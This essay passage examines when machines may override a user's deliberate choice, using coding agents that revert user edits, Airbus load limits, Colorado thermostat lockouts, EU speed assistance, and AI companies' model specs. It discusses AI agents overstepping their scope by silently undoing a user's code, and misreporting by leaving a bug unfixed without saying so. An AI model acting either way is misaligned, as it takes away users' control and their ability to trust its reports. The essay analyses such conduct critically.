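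In the same collection, 83% of users whose awareness was known had noticed the harm immediately. That figure probably overstates how easy harm is to detect, because people can't report damage they never discover, and a deleted folder is easier to notice than a number changed from 90 to 30.

Even when an interface shows every difference, a user can miss the one that matters among 200 lines of new code. If the harness recorded which lines the user had typed, it could list any that the agent had changed at the top of the reply, or ask the user before saving those changes. The harness should act on this record itself, as Kubernetes does, because just passing it to the model backfired in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment.

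Ordinary Git history is too coarse to separate a developer's changes from an agent's. It records who made each commit, but a single commit may contain lines from both under the developer's name. It also doesn't cover uncommitted changes.

Undo helps a user once she has found that the assistant reversed her change. Where the reports showed whether users could recover, 31% of cases were easy to repair, for instance with a Git command, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. Git often couldn't help because it had no record of the lost work. It doesn't store files that the user has told it to ignore, and it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

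Some undo commands serve the agent instead of the user. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* describes one called `undo_edit`, which let Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 revert the last edit to a file. The version for Claude 4 models doesn't support it. Such a command can help an agent undo its own mistake, but it must revert only the agent's last edit. If the software restores the previous version of the file, it may remove something the user has typed since.

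The same applies to an undo button for the user. Suppose the agent adds the progress bar and resets the timeout from 90 to 30, and the developer then corrects the bar's label. If she notices the reset and presses a button that restores the whole file, she gets her 90 back but loses both the bar and her correction. A button that reversed only the change to the timeout would be more useful.

The experimental evidence for these measures comes mostly from the typing studies described earlier. Marking corrections may have helped WiseType users, but participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study left many wrong corrections in place even though they could undo them with backspace. Those participants could see each correction moments after typing the word, but a developer may take weeks to notice the value 30. She needs an undo that reverts that one line and keeps everything she has written since.

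## Is it ever right to undo what a user meant to do?

Most of the reversals described so far happened because a system misread a person's action or never registered it. But some machines overrule people by design, including people who know what they are doing.

### Pulling harder than the wings allow

A pilot who pulls out of a dive too sharply can damage or break the aircraft's wings. Pilots measure the load in G, where 1 G is the ordinary pull of gravity, and airliners usually have a limit of 2.5 G.

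On recent Airbus aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Airbus (2023) says this technology, largely introduced on the A320 in 1988, let the company extend *flight envelope protection* to all the critical operating limits. If the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers allow at most 2.5 G. Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* calls these limits "hard" and says the crew can't manually select the backup mode that removes them.

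Boeing's stated philosophy is that the pilot is "the final authority", an approach Airways describes as "command, don't constrain". On the 777 and later models, the controls resist and warnings sound as the pilot nears a limit, but in an emergency she can push past it.

The case for hard limits rests partly on human error, which Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* blames for most airline accidents. Hard limits also free the pilot from judging how hard she can safely pull, because, as Marginal Revolution's *More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems* (2013) points out, she can pull back as hard as she likes without breaking the aircraft.

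Some pilots reply that breaking the aircraft isn't always the worst outcome. Aviation Today (1999) quotes Captain Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft design for the Air Line Pilots Association. He accepted that more than 3.8 G might damage the structure, but said it is "more severely compromised by terrain impact". Pilots who share his view cite a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that went out of control over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled well over 2.5 G while recovering.

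Rogers's argument is stronger at high speed than at low speed. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of airspeed, so an aircraft can reach 2.5 G only at or above about 1.6 times its stall speed in level flight. On approach to landing, it typically flies at about 1.3 times that stall speed, and the wing stalls at about 1.7 G. The load limit therefore doesn't restrict the pilot there, and the stall protection lets her pull fully back without losing lift. At higher speeds, the limit could prevent a turn or climb that the wings might have survived.

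Hard limits also depend on accurate sensors. In November 2014, two frozen sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 wrongly indicated that it was close to stalling. The stall protection lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent.

The aviation industry hasn't settled on one approach. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a safety recommendation for new airliners, accepts either hard or soft limits. According to the Marginal Revolution post, people exaggerate the difference, since Boeing's aircraft also reduce power at excessive speeds and push the nose down in a stall.

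Even a hard limit interferes less than a reversal. It stops the pilot's action at a known boundary and leaves everything up to that boundary in place. A coding agent could similarly refuse a timeout above a published maximum.

### A locked thermostat in Colorado

Unlike envelope protection, which serves the pilot as well as her passengers, a power company's control of a customer's thermostat mainly serves other people. Xcel Energy's AC Rewards programme in Colorado lets the company adjust customers' thermostats on the hottest days. According to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022), customers receive a $100 credit and then $25 a year. They can normally override the company's setting, but not during an "energy emergency".

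On Tuesday 30 August 2022, the temperature reached 90 °F and a power plant went offline. Xcel declared an energy emergency, the first since the programme began six years earlier, and locked 22,000 customers' thermostats for hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that one customer's thermostat, Talarico's, displayed a message about the emergency and stayed at "78 or 79". Other customers reported temperatures of up to 88 °F at home. An adequate air conditioner set to 79 °F should keep a house well below 88 °F, so those homes may have had higher settings or weaker equipment.

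News reports differ on how many people had joined. KNSI (2022) reports roughly 45,600, while Boston 25 News reports 22,000, which may be the number locked out. Either way, fewer than 4% of Xcel's 1.3 million customers in the state had agreed to give up some control.

Xcel's action is easy to defend in principle. A grid has to match supply and demand at every moment, and if demand is too high, the company may have to cut off whole neighbourhoods, including people who never joined. A few hours in a hot house is usually less harmful than a blackout. One customer's override would make no difference, but customers most want to override on the hottest days, when reducing demand matters most, so an agreement that let everyone opt out on those days would be of little use. Xcel's vice president Emmett Romine also pointed out that people had chosen to join for the incentives.

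That consent was weaker than it looks. Talarico said he could normally override such a message, so he had learned to expect the final say. Some customers told KNSI they felt dumb for signing up. The person who accepted the $25 may also live with a baby or a frail parent who never consented.

Xcel could answer much of this without giving up the lock. It could exempt households that register a medical need, or let anyone override the lock if they give up that year's payment. The second option would help people for whom the heat is dangerous, but customers who don't mind losing $25 could also use it. If too many did, Xcel would lose the reduction in demand it was relying on.

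### The speed warning that comes back every morning

The European Union protects other road users with a milder rule. Under its General Safety Regulation of 2019, every new car sold there since July 2024 must have *intelligent speed assistance*, which detects the speed limit from signs or maps and alerts a driver who exceeds it. Manufacturers can use a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back, or an automatic reduction in speed. The driver can always exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator. She can also switch the system off, but it must come back on each time she starts the car.

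A driver who switches the system off on Monday may want it off for good, but on Tuesday the car restores the legal default, much as a thermostat returns to its schedule after a temporary hold.

If drivers are entitled to switch off a system that reads road signs and warns them, making them do so every day may seem like petty harassment. The complaint is stronger when the system misreads signs, because drivers who get repeated false warnings learn to press the button without thinking. The main reply is that a permanent "off" setting would often outlast the reason for it. For example, someone who silenced the system because it misread one sign might drive without it for years.

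The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend this kind of arrangement in *Nudge* (2008). Under *libertarian paternalism*, as they call it, the designer sets the default she thinks best and keeps the alternatives easy to choose. Speed assistance is only partly paternalistic, since it also protects pedestrians, who have no say in whether the driver switches it off.

Research on earlier systems suggests that such a default helps, but it helps least with the drivers who cause the most concern. *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation deliver?* (Lai and Carsten, 2012) analysed British road trials of cars that held drivers to the speed limit unless they overrode the system. Drivers sped less, but they tended to override the system on roads where it was perhaps most needed. *Would those who need ISA, use it?* (Jamson, 2006) found that people inclined to speed were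 less likely to use a voluntary system.

Turning the system back on every day should reach drivers who would never have switched it on themselves. It won't stop a determined speeder, who can switch it off every morning. Neither study tested the EU's rule. Both involved systems that limited the car's speed, whereas many cars now on sale only sound a warning.

### When the user is simply wrong

A user's edit may also defeat the user's own purpose. In SWE-Touch, for example, the simulated user asks for a bug fix but insists on code that prevents it. The agent can restore the old code, keep the edit and leave the bug unfixed, or stop and explain that it can't fix the bug without undoing the edit.

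The philosopher Sarah Conly provides the best argument for restoring the old code. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people often choose badly by their own standards because human reasoning has predictable flaws. She concludes that governments may force people to choose better when their choice really conflicts with their long-term goals, the intervention works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no other method is more efficient.

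Undoing the wrong edit seems to meet most of Conly's conditions. The user wants a working program, her code prevents it, and the agent can remove that code in seconds. But force isn't the most efficient method here. Conly defends force largely because information often fails to change behaviour, as with smoking. A developer has no such craving to overcome, so one sentence explaining why her code blocks the repair may be enough.

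John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force her to do anything. He argued in part that outsiders rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the particular case. An agent makes this error if it resets a timeout to the usual 30 seconds when the developer raised it because she knows her server is slow.

Yet Mill allowed an exception for a case much like the faulty edit. If a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. Mill thought this doesn't infringe the man's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, we should warn him and let him decide. The developer doesn't want a broken program either, but a failing test isn't urgent. Since the agent has time to warn her, Mill's exception doesn't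 permit it to restore the old code.

### What the AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published norms closer to Mill's position than to Conly's. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

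In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to the faulty edit. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to facts she has overlooked, and to raise them when appropriate. But the model must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision she has already made. An agent breaks this rule if it removes her code because it is sure she would agree if she understood the problem.

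Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", according to its summary of Claude's constitution. The professional standards in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) include staying within the scope of what one has been asked and authorised to do, and flagging a course of action that seems mistaken while respecting the other person's final decision. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match these aims.

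The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was more specific about scope. It required an assistant to always stay within the limits agreed with the user, even when going further seemed to be in her interest. If the task needed it to go beyond them, the assistant had to ask. It also had to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones.

Taken together, the rules in that version support stopping to explain. One of them could seem to favour keeping the edit and failing, because when two instructions from the same person conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. A later "keep my code" would therefore override "fix the bug". But OpenAI also told the model to consider the purpose behind an instruction, and to lean towards asking before any action with serious downsides if the user might have made a mistake.

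Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but he objects to several changes. One moved the principle about controlling side effects from the "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the "user" level. Under the 2025 definitions, user-level principles can be overridden by users and by developers who build products on OpenAI's models. A developer could therefore tell its assistant to be less careful about side effects, and the user might never see that instruction. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus judged the change to make no functional difference, given what users could already do.

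### What has she authorised?

Whether an agent should undo a user's deliberate choice depends on what the user asked for. Suppose a developer's uploads fail because she set a timeout of 3 seconds, and she asks the agent to find the cause and fix it. Her request covers changing the timeout, so the agent should change it and tell her, even if she chose it on purpose. If she asked for a progress bar instead, the timeout is outside the task, and the agent should only mention the problem. And if she has said that the timeout must stay at 3 seconds, the agent can explain why the uploads fail but shouldn't change it.

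Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug but insists on keeping code that prevents the fix. She has authorised the repair but refused permission to remove her code. She also hasn't agreed to a false report of success. If the agent keeps her code, fails to fix the bug and says nothing, she is left believing that the bug is gone, which can do as much harm as silently undoing her edit.

The agent can stop without abandoning the work. It can leave her files alone, build a working version in a separate copy of the project, and tell her which of her lines it had to change there. If she is away until morning, she can choose between the two versions when she returns. This takes some of her time and would become a nuisance if the agent did it over every small disagreement, but it seems well worth it when an edit makes the whole task fail.

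This approach also allows for the agent being wrong. As described earlier in the argument about obedience, an assistant does harm when it disobeys because its model of the user leaves out something she cares about. Her code might handle a case that the tests don't cover. If the agent's version is only a proposal, she can reject it without having to recover anything.

### Four conditions, and where they conflict

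These cases suggest four possible conditions for a legitimate reversal: the user agreed to it beforehand, she is told about it, she can contest it, and it prevents imminent harm.

| Case | Agreed beforehand | Notice | A way to contest it | Harm that can't wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus's load limit | Yes, by flying the type | Yes, in training | No, in normal operation | Yes |
| The Colorado lockout | Yes, by the account holder | Yes, on the thermostat | No, until the emergency ended | Yes, on Xcel's account |
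| EU speed assistance | No, but the law requires it | Yes | Yes, with a button or the pedal | Sometimes |
| An agent that silently restores a timeout | No | No | Only if the user notices | No |
| An agent that removes a wrong edit and says so | No, the user refused | Yes | Yes, by putting it back | No |

Requiring all four conditions would rule out every case in the table, including the load limit. The last two conditions tend to conflict, because a harm that can't wait leaves little time for an objection, and a load limit that every customer can lift won't keep the grid running. Speed assistance often acts when the harm isn't urgent, but a driver can contest it in a second or two.

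A more workable rule is that a reversal always needs authority and notice, plus either an easy way to contest it or a harm that can't wait. Airbus's limit and the lockout pass because the harm they prevent can't wait, and speed assistance passes because it is easy to contest. Both agents fail. The agent that announces its change meets two of the original conditions, and the announcement makes the reversal easier to repair, but the reversal is still illegitimate because neither the user nor a law authorized it.

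Authority is harder to establish than it looks in the table, because the person who agreed may not be the person affected. In Colorado, the account holder agreed for the whole household. In a software team, a colleague may have written the rule that all timeouts are 30 seconds before the developer joined. Even if that rule applies to her, it may only govern how the agent writes new code, without giving it permission to rewrite hers. People also forget what they agreed to. A customer who joined AC Rewards in its first year may have forgotten the clause about emergencies after six summers, and a reminder each spring would have made the lockout easier to defend.

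Mill's bridge is a harder case for this rule, because the passer-by who seizes the man has no authority agreed beforehand and is still right to do it. A coding assistant could face a similar case. Suppose a developer starts a command to delete a test database, and the assistant detects that the command is connected to the live database, which holds customers' records. The records may be gone before the assistant gets permission to intervene. Under the strict rule on scope in OpenAI's 2025 document, the assistant would have to let the command run unless its agreed role covered stopping it.

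There is good reason to be stricter with a machine than with a passer-by. Mill's exception applies to a bridge that people have established to be unsafe, but a machine usually judges the urgency itself and may be wrong, as when MCAS responded to a stall that existed only in a faulty sensor's readings. A flawed rule in a popular assistant will also interfere with every user who meets the same conditions, while a passer-by who misjudges a bridge inconveniences one man.

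The assistant could pause the command and ask the developer whether she meant the live database. Answering would take her a few seconds, and the pause would save the records if she had made a mistake. Designers can also get permission in advance, while users have time to think about it, by asking at installation whether the assistant may briefly hold any command that would destroy data.
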